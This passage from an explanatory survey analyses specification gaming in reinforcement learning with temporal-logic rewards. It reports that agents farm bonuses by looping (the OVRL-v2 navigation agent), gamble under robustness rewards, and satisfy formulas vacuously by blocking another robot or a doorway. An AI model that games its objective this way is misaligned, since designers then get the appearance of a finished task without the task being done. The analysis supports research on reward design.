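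The same three researchers later found that the rewards used in place of these formulas are often easier to learn. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves this for discounted reward machines and for a reward based on limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that are identical for their first 66 steps differ in total reward by less than 0.01. By contrast, two runs can be identical for a million steps even though only one of them reaches the goal. An algorithm can therefore guarantee a near-optimal policy for the substitute reward without guaranteeing one for the formula.

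A weaker guarantee is possible for the formula itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works in stages to find a policy for reaching a goal. At stage $k$, it assumes that no transition has a probability below $1/2^k$ and aims for a policy within $1/2^k$ of the best, with at most a $1/2^k$ chance of error. If the rarest transition has probability 0.001, the assumption holds from stage 10 onwards. The chances of error add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes and eventually outputs only optimal policies. The designer can't tell when this happens, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

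The result limits what advocates of temporal-logic rewards can promise, although an agent that fails for lack of data is not gaming the specification. Adding a deadline makes a formula learnable and gives it an exact reward, but it also changes the task. For example, a robot that has to avoid plants for only 1,000 steps can walk over one at step 1,001 and still satisfy the formula.

### Farming a bonus by going round in circles

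Designers often try to speed up learning with bonuses for partial progress through the automaton. Suppose that the coffee machine needs two steps to fill a cup, and the robot must therefore stay there for two steps in a row:

$$F(\textit{coffee} \wedge X\,\textit{coffee})$$

The automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the robot arrives at the machine. If the robot stays for the next step, the automaton moves to its accepting state, $u_A$, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. If the robot leaves, the automaton returns to $u_0$.

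Now add a bonus of 1 for each move from $u_0$ to $u_1$. A robot that stays for both steps collects the bonus and then the task reward, which are worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that steps on and off the machine forever collects the bonus every second step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

It earns almost three times as much and never fills a cup. This is the most familiar form of specification gaming. The designer created the loophole by adding a bonus for arriving, which the formula does not reward.

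Potential-based shaping, which Camacho and colleagues use, removes the gain. The designer gives each automaton state $u$ a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. Let Φ be 1 in $u_1$ and 0 in the other two states. Stepping onto the machine then earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and stepping off earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.9 and the loop earns a total of 0.

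The discount factor in the formula matters. A plain difference, $\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$, would pay 1 for stepping on and charge 1 for stepping off, which leaves a profit of 0.1 per loop after discounting. The totals are:

| Behaviour | Fixed bonus | Plain difference | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on and off forever | 5.26 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Stay for two steps and finish | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

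The same cancellation happens on any path. Over $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the shaping rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same state, so the second term can't affect their ranking. The first term goes to 0 over an endless run, but if a time limit ends the episode early, a robot in $u_1$ keeps some unearned reward. Setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends removes that reward.

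This protection doesn't always speed up learning. Camacho and colleagues found that it did in two grid environments but not in WaterWorld, the only environment where they used a neural network.

A trained agent found a loop of this kind in a navigation task with a hand-written reward. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot trained to find the place shown in a photograph. Its reward, taken from earlier work, included a bonus for turning towards the goal, which applied only within a certain distance of it. The agent learned to enter this zone, turn to face the goal, leave, and turn away again outside the zone, where doing so carried no penalty. It repeated this without ever ending the episode. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because it appears only when training is run at a large enough scale.

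They fixed it by treating the robot as facing directly away from the goal whenever it is outside the zone, and rewarding changes in that angle. The robot then loses everything it gained inside the zone when it leaves. Because the reward is a plain difference between angles, the gains and losses cancel exactly only without discounting, but they report that the agent stopped exploiting the reward. In a comparison using a smaller vision network, the share of successful runs hardly changed (59.9% against 60.6%), while a score that also accounts for route length rose from 27.9 to 33.5.

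### Partial credit without a loop

Progress bonuses can be unsafe even when an agent can't collect them by looping. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) describes a reward for getting closer to the automaton's accepting state, given only when the agent makes a move that it can't later undo. Loops earn nothing under this rule, but the highest-reward policy may still never complete the task.

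In their example, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. Each of the two flags earns 1, and γ is 0.9. They compare three policies:

- One collects a blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time.
- Another collects the orange flag at step 16 and a blue flag at step 20, which completes the task.
- The last walks straight onto the yellow flag at step 5, which ends the episode in failure.

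The policy that completes the task earns $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34$, while the one that runs out of time earns $0.9^{9} \approx 0.39$. Kwon and colleagues then added a penalty for each step without progress, which made the ranking worse. The policy that walks onto the yellow flag scored highest, at −0.69, because it stopped the penalties soonest. The policy that completes the task scored lowest, at −1.33.

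Both results are specification gaming caused by the added rewards, not by the formula. With potential-based shaping and the potential set to 0 at the end of every episode, a reward of 1 for completing the task would add $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ to the return of the policy that completes it and nothing to the returns of the other two.

Kwon and colleagues instead change the rewards during training. If the agent's success rate stays too low, the system increases the reward for the stages the agent has not reached. In their example, one update raises the reward for the final flag from 1 to 101. The policy that completes the task then earns about 13.8, while the one that stops after a single flag still earns 0.39. They show that after a finite number of such updates, the highest-reward policy gets as far through the task as any policy can. The method relies on checking whether the automaton has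 reached its accepting state, which shows when the rewards have diverged from the formula.

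## How agents exploit the robustness degree

The robustness degree gives partial credit without any added bonus. A robot that stops one metre short of its goal scores higher than one that stops five metres short, and a positive score guarantees that the robot satisfied the formula on that run. But training compares average scores over many runs, and most learning algorithms also need a reward at every step, so designers have to split the score for a whole run into smaller rewards. Either averaging or splitting the scores can cause a policy that often fails to rank above one that always succeeds.

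### A higher average from more failures

Suppose a robot has to drive into a loading bay, and its robustness degree is how far inside it gets, in metres. A cautious policy always stops 0.5 metres inside. A bold policy gets 3 metres inside in 80% of runs and stops 1 metre short in the rest.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 |

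Training on expected robustness favours the bold policy. It would still do so if the bold policy reached the bay in only 40% of runs, which would give it an average robustness of 0.6. If every position inside the bay is equally good, this is specification gaming, because the policy fails more often in order to gain depth that has no value. A designer worried about sensor errors might accept a few failures for more depth, but would want to choose how many.

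The two objectives do sometimes agree. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, set out to prove that the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. Their result covers formulas of the form "eventually ψ" and has three conditions:

- Each state, which includes the robot's last few positions, either guarantees ψ or rules it out.
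- The robustness degree has an upper and a lower limit.
- A state that is closer to satisfying ψ, or deeper inside the region where ψ holds, is at least as likely to exceed any given robustness value.

Let $p$ be the satisfaction probability, $m^+$ the average margin of the successful runs and $m^-$ the average shortfall of the failed ones. Then

$$\text{expected robustness} = p\,m^+ - (1-p)\,m^-$$

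The proof shows that this quantity rises with $p$ when $m^+$ and $m^-$ are fixed. The proof's conclusion, that maximising the quantity also maximises $p$, would hold if every policy had the same $m^+$ and the same $m^-$, but policies can differ in both. The loading bay can meet every condition on the list, since 3 metres inside is deeper than 0.5 metres inside, and both are better than stopping short. The conclusion still fails there because the bold policy has a much larger $m^+$.

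A designer could cap the score at 0.5, in which case the cautious policy still averages 0.5 and the bold one drops to 0.2. However, a cap on successes doesn't stop larger failures from lowering the average more. A policy that succeeds in 90% of runs and otherwise stops 10 metres short averages −0.55 under the same cap, which puts it below the bold policy even though it succeeds more often. Also giving every failure the same score would fix the ranking but remove the partial credit.

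### Breaking the score into steps

Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the robustness degree of "eventually reach the region" is a maximum over the run. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, bridge this gap with a standard approximation called log-sum-exp. For any $n$ numbers and any $b > 0$,

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\le\; \frac{1}{b}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{b x_i} \;\le\; \max(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \frac{1}{b}\log n$$

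A large $b$ makes the approximation close. With eight numbers and $b = 50$, the error is at most 0.042.

The logarithm still applies to the whole run, so Aksaray and colleagues drop it and keep the sum. For an "eventually" formula, the agent earns $e^{b x_t}$ at each step. For an "always" formula, which needs a minimum, it earns $-e^{-b x_t}$. The designer sets $x_t$ to the robustness degree at that step to maximize robustness, or to 1 when the requirement holds at that step and 0 when it doesn't to maximize the probability of satisfaction.

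A small counterexample, which does not appear in their paper, shows how this changes the task. A robot must reach a region at some point in a run of eight states, and it starts outside. It has two options:

- It can take a route that always passes through the region exactly once.
- It can take a gamble. Half the time it gets into the region straight away and stays for the remaining seven states, and half the time it never arrives.

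With the reward for satisfaction probability, a state inside the region earns $e^b$ and a state outside earns 1. The sure visit therefore earns $e^b + 7$. The gamble earns $7e^b + 1$ when it succeeds and 8 when it fails, which averages $3.5e^b + 4.5$. The gamble's advantage is

$$(3.5e^b + 4.5) - (e^b + 7) = 2.5\,(e^b - 1)$$

This is positive for every $b$ above 0, so the agent always does better by gambling, even though the gamble halves its chance of satisfying the formula. The formula requires one visit to the region, but the reward increases with every state the robot spends there.

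| Option | Satisfaction probability | Expected sum of rewards | Expected score with the logarithm, $b = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure visit | 1 | $e^b + 7$ | 1.00 |
| Gamble | 0.5 | $3.5e^b + 4.5$ | 0.54 |

Taking the logarithm would have prevented the problem, as the last column shows. It shrinks a sevenfold reward to a score of 1.04, so extra visits add little.

Aksaray and colleagues argue that dropping the logarithm is harmless because the logarithm is an increasing function. This is true when comparing two individual runs, but not when comparing averages. For example, a guaranteed 100 has a lower average than an even chance of 1,000 or 1, but a higher average logarithm (2 against 1.5, in base 10). Their proof swaps the logarithm and the expectation, which is valid only if each policy always produces the same run.

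The error undermines the paper's main guarantee, that the trained policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most $(\log n)/b$. With eight states and $b = 50$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the guarantee implies a satisfaction probability of at least 0.958, but the gamble gives 0.5. For $b$ below about 4.16, the bound is loose enough to allow this result, but the agent still gambles.

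"Always" formulas have a similar flaw. Suppose a robot must stay on a path for all eight states of a run. A sloppy policy steps off once in every run, so it never satisfies the formula. A better policy stays on the path for the whole run 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves after the first state and doesn't return. With $b = 50$, each state off the path lowers the reward by 1, and each state on it has almost no effect. The sloppy policy loses 1 per run and the better one loses 1.4 on average, so the agent learns the sloppy policy, even though it never satisfies the formula.

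Using the robustness degree in these sums makes the agent gamble even more on an "eventually" formula, because the exponential magnifies small differences in depth. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' environments, the robustness degree is 0.5 in the cell at the near corner of the target region and 1.5 in the deepest cell. With $b = 50$, the reward for visiting the deepest cell is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times the reward for visiting the near corner. A one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the deepest cell would therefore have a higher expected reward than a certain visit to the near corner.

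The agents trained in this environment did not use this exploit. The robot moved on a 6-by-6 grid and had seven time steps to reach the region. Each move went as intended with probability 0.93. Over 1,000 test runs, the policy trained for satisfaction probability succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the policy trained for robustness succeeded every time. The robot could enter the region, go to the deepest cell and stay there, so the behaviour with the highest reward also satisfied the formula. The exploit requires an environment in which the robot can spend more time in the region or go deeper into it only by accepting a higher risk of failure.

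### One requirement in the wrong units

Even without the sums, the minimum in the robustness degree can let one requirement dominate the rest. In their work on the toast-placing robot, Li and colleagues present the minimum as an advantage because only the worst-satisfied requirement affects the score at any moment, so the agent works on that one. But which requirement counts as worst depends on the units. They warn that if one part of the formula changes on a different scale from the others, the agent may devote all its effort to that part.

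The robot's gripper position runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (open), while its arm position varies by centimetres. Suppose the formula requires the arm to reach the slot and the gripper to be in the correct position, and measures distance in metres and the gripper in its own units. One policy does both in 95% of runs, with a margin of 0.02 metres, but in the other 5% the gripper is 20 units off. Another policy always positions the gripper correctly but stops the arm 0.3 metres short of the slot every time.

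| Policy | Success rate | Expected robustness, original units | Expected robustness, gripper units divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 95% | −0.981 | 0.009 |
| Always stops short | 0% | −0.300 | −0.300 |

In the original units, the policy that never reaches the slot scores higher. Rare gripper errors lower the score so much that the agent gains more by eliminating them than by moving the arm to the slot. Dividing the gripper's margin by 100 reverses the ranking.

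Li and colleagues did this kind of normalisation by hand and left an automatic method to future work. The scale factors work much like the weights in a hand-written reward, since they determine how many units of gripper error count as much as a centimetre of arm error. They are harder to notice than those weights because multiplying a margin by 100 doesn't change which runs satisfy the formula, so a reviewer who checks the formula's meaning would find nothing wrong.

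### Why robustness can still train better agents

Despite these flaws, robustness outperformed satisfaction probability in the early experiments. Jones et al. and Aksaray et al. each trained a simulated robot to reach a region and, in a harder task, to keep returning to two regions. The table gives the results for their trained policies over 500 or 1,000 test runs.

| Experiment | Trained for | Satisfaction probability | Average robustness |
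|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: reach a region | Probability | 1 | 0.229 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.262 |
| Jones: keep visiting two regions | Probability | 0 | −0.643 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.105 |
| Aksaray: reach a region | Probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Aksaray: keep visiting two regions | Probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

Jones and colleagues point out that training on the probability reward is sure to find the policy most likely to satisfy the specification only if training is unlimited. They trained for 1,200 episodes on the harder task. A robot that almost managed to alternate between the two regions earned nothing from the probability reward, so its search was essentially random until it happened to succeed. The robustness reward scored near misses higher than worse failures, which guided the search towards success.

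Aksaray and colleagues give the same explanation for the gap between 0.936 and 0.732 after 2,000 episodes. Their reward for satisfaction probability gave some partial credit by adding up separate rewards for each three-step stretch of the run. But within a stretch, a near miss received the same reward as a complete failure. Since the sum of these rewards can also rank policies wrongly, part of the gap could come from the reward itself rather than slow learning. Both papers describe only one trained policy for each reward, so chance may also have affected the exact size of the gap.

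Robustness has two further advantages. If no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so an agent rewarded for that probability has no reason to choose one policy over another. A robustness reward still leads the agent to get as close to satisfying the formula as possible. The second advantage is that a wide margin makes success more likely when random disturbances push a robot around. Jones and colleagues suggest this is why the two rewards performed so similarly on their easier task, in which a robot deep inside a region was less likely to drift out of it.

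Robustness is therefore a useful guide when most failures are near misses and a wider margin protects against noise. It misleads when the agent can widen the margin only by risking failure, and a designer may not know in advance which kind of environment the agent will face.

### Other ways to combine margins

Several researchers have tried to keep the partial credit and change how the score combines margins. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) address what they call shadowing, in which taking the minimum hides progress on every requirement except the one with the smallest margin. Singh and Saha object to the minimum for the same reason.

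Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no replacement for the minimum can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** the score has the right sign, so it separates success from failure.
- **Idempotence:** if every margin equals ρ, the score is also ρ.
- **Smoothness:** the score has no sudden jumps or kinks.

If one of two requirements has a margin of exactly 0, a sound and continuous score must be 0 however large the other margin is, because the score has to change sign at that point. The score is therefore flat along both axes at the origin. If it is also smooth, raising both margins from 0 to a tiny ε must leave it at almost exactly 0, but idempotence requires it to be ε.

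Their own metric gives up smoothness only where two or more requirements tie for the lowest margin. When at least one requirement fails, it takes the lowest margin $\rho_{\min}$ and calculates

$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_{\min}\, e^{(1+\nu)\tilde\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}}, \qquad \tilde\rho_i = \frac{\rho_i - \rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\min}}$$

The parameter ν controls how closely the result follows the ordinary minimum. They also prove that any metric with their full list of desirable properties must sometimes fall when a margin rises. With ν = 3, the value in their experiments, and one requirement stuck at −1, the score changes as follows:

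| Margin of the other requirement | Ordinary minimum | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.000 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.924 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.970 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.998 |

An agent that can't yet fix the first requirement scores best by leaving the other one violated at about −0.6. If it satisfies that requirement comfortably, it loses almost all the partial credit. The effect is small, and a positive score still means success, unlike with Singh and Saha's smoothed average. But the repair creates a new incentive to break a rule. It also doesn't fix the loading-bay problem, which comes from averaging over runs and not from how the score combines margins within a single run.

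In their experiment, a simulated robot had to visit two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. They trained it 25 times with each of three metrics: the ordinary minimum, the new metric, and an earlier one based on arithmetic and geometric means. In some conditions they guided the search with a funnel, which sets limits on the robustness of each requirement and tightens them over time. The table shows how often training found a solution that the robot's motors could carry out.

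| Metric | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic–geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New metric | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new metric reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the ordinary minimum, but without guidance the minimum succeeded more often. More partial credit is not always better, even for learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the mean-based metric did badly because it gives too much credit for improving individual requirements, which drew the search towards a solution that the robot could not physically perform.

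### Short windows, funnels and tubes

Other repairs give the agent feedback during the run. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, reward each state according to the robustness of a short stretch of the run that follows it, which was 15 steps long in their cart-pole experiment. They also used a version of robustness with values between 0 and 1, which limits how far one requirement can outweigh the others but removes the sign that separates success from failure. Because the agent still maximises a sum of rewards, many good stretches can make up for a bad one, even when the formula requires a condition to hold at every step.

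A funnel can itself provide the reward. The designer sets bounds on the robustness degree that tighten over time, and the agent earns more for keeping within them. Jagabathula and colleagues note that existing funnel rewards cover only a fragment of signal temporal logic. Their alternative is the moving region, or tube, that guarantees satisfaction if the robot never leaves it. For a spherical tube, the reward at each step is proportional to

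$$\text{radius of the tube} - \text{distance from its centre}$$

This is positive inside the tube and negative outside. The tube already accounts for the order and deadlines in the formula, so the agent needs to know only its current position and the time, not its past path.

The guarantee applies only to robots that stay in the tube, but the reward lets a robot make up for time outside it with time near the centre. Suppose the radius is 1 and the reward at each step is the radius minus the robot's distance from the centre. A robot that stays 0.9 from the centre for ten steps earns 1 in total and satisfies the formula. A robot that spends nine steps at the centre and one at a distance of 2 earns 8, although it has left the tube and may have hit an obstacle. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the tube reward doesn't cancel over the run.

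In the cart-pole test by Jagabathula and colleagues, a trained agent had to swing the pole upright, move the cart to one region between 10 and 12 seconds, and move it to another between 18 and 20 seconds. The cart strayed slightly outside its tube during the first of these periods and then recovered. The researchers report that the agent completed the task, and they present the recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary. They acknowledge that a brief excursion could cause a collision and that their method gives no hard guarantee. The excursion may have been a trade of the kind described above or simply imprecise control, and the reported trajectory isn't enough to tell which.

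Another drawback of tubes is that they can penalise behaviour the designer would accept, which is the opposite of gaming. In a spacecraft test, the formula allowed either of two intermediate targets, but a single narrow tube has to pass through one of them, so the agent loses reward for using the other.

### Reward machines with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid expected robustness because of the problem that the loading bay illustrates. Their reward machine keeps a list of timed obligations, such as "return to the centre within 30 steps", and a clock for each. At every step, it rewards the agent according to how many of these obligations the agent has not violated. They scale the rewards so that the highest possible return is 1, and prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

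The guarantee doesn't extend to lower returns. When a formula joins two obligations with "and", the machine gives each half the credit. A policy that always meets one obligation and never the other earns about 0.5, while a policy that meets both in 40% of runs and neither in the rest earns about 0.4. The agent would therefore choose the policy that never satisfies the formula. This is again a calculation, not observed behavior from a trained agent, and it can matter only where no available policy comes close to certain success.

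The evaluation used five simulated control environments, including a cart-pole and several robot arms. An easier formula required the agent to visit two target regions in order while avoiding unsafe ones. A harder one also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The experiments compared agents trained with reward machines to agents that received a robustness score at each step and had either past observations or a network with memory.

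On the easier formula, the reward-machine agents quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the others kept up in only one environment. On the harder formula, the agents trained on robustness did much worse, while the reward-machine agents stayed at or near the best possible rate. This reverses the result from 2015 and 2016, when robustness did better than rewards based on success.

The experiment changed the agents' information as well as their reward, though. The reward-machine agents received the machine's record of their obligations, which the other agents had to work out from their history. The other agents also maximised a sum of robustness scores, so the test is not a clean comparison between expected robustness and satisfaction probability. A version of the reward machine that treated each condition as true or false, with no credit for margins, helps separate the effects. Its satisfaction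 rates were generally close to those of the full version, so an agent with a good record of its progress may need little partial credit for near misses.

The record was limited to 50 entries in these experiments, and the machine treated any further obligations as failures. A robot that did everything right could therefore lose reward on a long task with many overlapping deadlines. This is the safer kind of error for preventing exploits, because a full record never leads to unearned reward.

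### What trained agents have done

The gambles in the loading bay and the eight-state run, and the reversal in the toaster example, are theoretical. Among trained agents, the clearest case involving the robustness degree is still Singh and Saha's swimmer, which drifted backwards and, without taking a gamble, scored as well as one that swam forwards.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh hoped that a temporal-logic reward would prevent a known exploit of the hand-written cart-pole reward. The usual reward gives 1 for each step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2 units of its starting point. Trained agents typically let the cart drift slowly to one side, because the episode ends before it goes out of bounds. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote a formula that requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees, and the cart to stay within 0.5 units and repeatedly slow almost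 to a stop. The agent trained on this formula learned to keep the pole up for longer, and learned this earlier in training. But a slowly drifting cart can also keep the pole up for a whole episode, so the time the pole stays up doesn't show whether the drift stopped.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* reports a failure in agents whose reward depended on temporal-logic formulas. A cart had to balance its pole, go to region A on the left, and then go to region B on the right and stay there. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. In ten training runs, some agents reached A and stayed there, earning around 800 in total, while successful agents earned around 3,000. Staying in A was not the best way to exploit the reward, since finishing the task would have earned more. These agents stayed because the reward there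 was steady and leaving risked dropping the pole.

The researchers fixed this with a second formula, which ends the episode if the cart stays left of centre for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten agents eventually reached totals of around 3,000. The rule works because the researchers had already seen where the carts got stuck. A cart that visited A and then hovered just to the right of centre would still collect 2 per step without triggering the rule.

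## Whether the formula says what its author meant

Even if a reward matches its formula exactly and training finds the best policy, the resulting behaviour may not be what the designer wanted. The clearest evidence comes from reactive synthesis, in which a tool takes a formula and a model of every move that a system and its surroundings can make, and calculates a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the surroundings do. Synthesis uses no reward or training, so if the strategy defeats the designer's purpose, the cause can't be a badly converted reward or insufficient training.

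### A robot that succeeds by blocking another

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a small maze. Walls separate the two rows in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. Neither robot can enter an occupied cell, and each has two corners that it should keep visiting for ever:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
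|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | First robot's goal | Passage | Second robot's goal |
| Lower row | Second robot's goal | Passage | First robot's goal |

The designer controls only the first robot. The second could park in the passage and make the task impossible, so the designer assumes that it keeps visiting its own goals. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be true when the first robot is at its goals, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ when the second is at its own. The specification is then

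$$(G\,F\,b_1 \wedge G\,F\,b_2) \;\rightarrow\; (G\,F\,a_1 \wedge G\,F\,a_2)$$

The designer intended the robots to take turns, with the first waiting for the second to go up and reach its corner before following. Instead, a synthesis tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false. An "if A then B" statement is true whenever A is false, so the first robot satisfies the formula without ever visiting its upper goal. If the second robot doesn't set off immediately, the first stays in the passage instead, with the same result.

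This is vacuous satisfaction. Majumdar and colleagues tried mazes of five sizes, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. Blocking is also much simpler than taking turns. In a maze with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states and the turn-taking strategy had 5,799.

A trained agent could learn the same trick. Suppose a coffee robot must go to the office after every request, G(*request* → F *office*). A robot that tries to respond to requests fails in 5% of runs, say because its battery dies. A robot that blocks the doorway never fails, because nobody can come in and make a request. Training to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula therefore favours the robot that blocks the doorway, with a probability of 1 rather than 0.95. Someone comparing clips of the two robots would choose the one that responds to requests, if the clips showed the people waiting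 outside.

### Why rewriting the formula doesn't fix the maze

Replacing "if" with "and" would require both robots to reach their goals. Synthesis would then fail, because the first robot can't make the second one move and so no strategy can guarantee that the formula is true. The designer wants a weaker requirement, that the first robot never makes it impossible for the second to reach its goals.

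Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy with this property non-conflicting. Let $L$ be the set of infinite runs that can occur under the strategy, and $A$ the set of runs in which the assumption holds. The requirement is

$$\text{prefixes}(L) = \text{prefixes}(L \cap A)$$

where a prefix is the beginning of a run, of any finite length. Whatever has happened so far, there must be some way for the run to continue that makes the assumption true. The blocking strategy violates this as soon as the first robot settles in the corner.

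LTL can't express the requirement, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. If every run in a set satisfies a formula, so does every run in any subset. Suppose the first robot leaves the way clear, and the second can set off at any time or stay idle forever. This set of runs is non-conflicting, since the second robot can always still set off. But the subset containing only the run in which it stays idle is conflicting. No LTL formula can accept the full set and reject this subset, and neither can an automaton that reads runs one at a time. The designer needs a branching-time logic, which can express that from every reachable state *some* path leads to the goal.

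Reinforcement learning can partly solve this problem. If the second robot actually moves around during training, the designer can reward only runs in which both robots keep reaching their goals, so blocking earns nothing. But if the second robot breaks down, the run earns nothing whatever the first robot does, so the first robot has no incentive to finish its own errand.

Majumdar and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that searches only for non-conflicting strategies. It found one for every maze but was slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 for the maze with 20 rows. They acknowledge that their requirement assumes a very flexible second robot. The requirement guarantees that some path stays open, but the second robot may be unable to use that path, for example because it first has to return to the lower left corner to recharge.

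### When an assumption fails by accident

An assumption can also fail without the controller causing it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared channel on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while it is switched off. The specification assumes that it is never switched off. If a user switches it off for a single step, the assumption is false for the whole run, and the specification no longer requires anything of the arbiter, even after the user switches it on again.

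An earlier automatic repair method dealt with this by deleting both the assumption and the rule against granting access while off. A controller could meet the new specification, but the specification ignored the switch. Georgescu and colleagues look for repairs that keep all the original rules, and they give two examples. One assumes only that the arbiter is on whenever it grants access:

$$G\big((\textit{grant}_1 \vee \textit{grant}_2) \rightarrow \textit{on}\big)$$

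As an ordinary LTL formula, however, this assumption is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter grants nothing while off. An arbiter that breaks the rule also makes the assumption false, and so satisfies the specification. The other repair assumes G F *on*, meaning that the arbiter is on infinitely often. Only the user controls the switch, so the arbiter can't make this assumption false. Both repairs look reasonable, but only the second avoids the loophole in the maze.

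### How well people write and read temporal logic

The designers in these examples knew what their formulas meant but overlooked a consequence. Many people who work with temporal logic misunderstand the formulas themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) began after two of its authors heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

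The researchers used answers from 90 students to find questions that people often get wrong, and then tested three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The questions were simple and involved coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

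| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers had all used LTL before, and most worked in formal methods. They did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. Writing formulas was harder than reading them for every group, and a reward designer has to write them. The participants had no tool for testing what their formulas meant, whereas a careful designer would have one.

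The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G), which can ruin a reward. Suppose a designer wants the robot to go to the office after every visit to the coffee machine, G(*coffee* → F *office*), but writes *coffee* → F *office*. Without the G, the formula requires a trip to the office only if the robot starts at the coffee machine. If it starts anywhere else, the formula is true whatever the robot does, so every policy earns the full reward and the training log shows a satisfaction probability of 1.

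The most common mistake in reading formulas was about "until". About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought that "A until B" could be true even if B never happened. A designer who believes this writes a stricter formula than intended, so the agent may lose reward for acceptable behaviour, but this doesn't create a loophole.

Some students also wrote (G *red*) U ¬*red* for a light that stays red for a while and then goes off. Greenman and colleagues, who study these misunderstandings, mistakenly describe this formula as unsatisfiable. Under the standard definition, it is true whenever the light is off at the first step, because ¬*red* already holds and G *red* is not required to hold at any step.

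### Reviewers who approve too much

A designer could ask someone else to check the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well this works on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a grid-based game of capture the flag, with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification would win. A reviewer looking for loopholes has to answer the same question, because an agent can exploit a single bad plan that satisfies the formula.

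Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it and still let blue lose. They averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for random guessing. More than half of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but fewer than half were right when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

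Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). But participants who had it were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Some participants were given the specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem.

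Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the judgements about sequences of states from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar bias. Participants recognised sequences that satisfied a formula more reliably than sequences that violated it.

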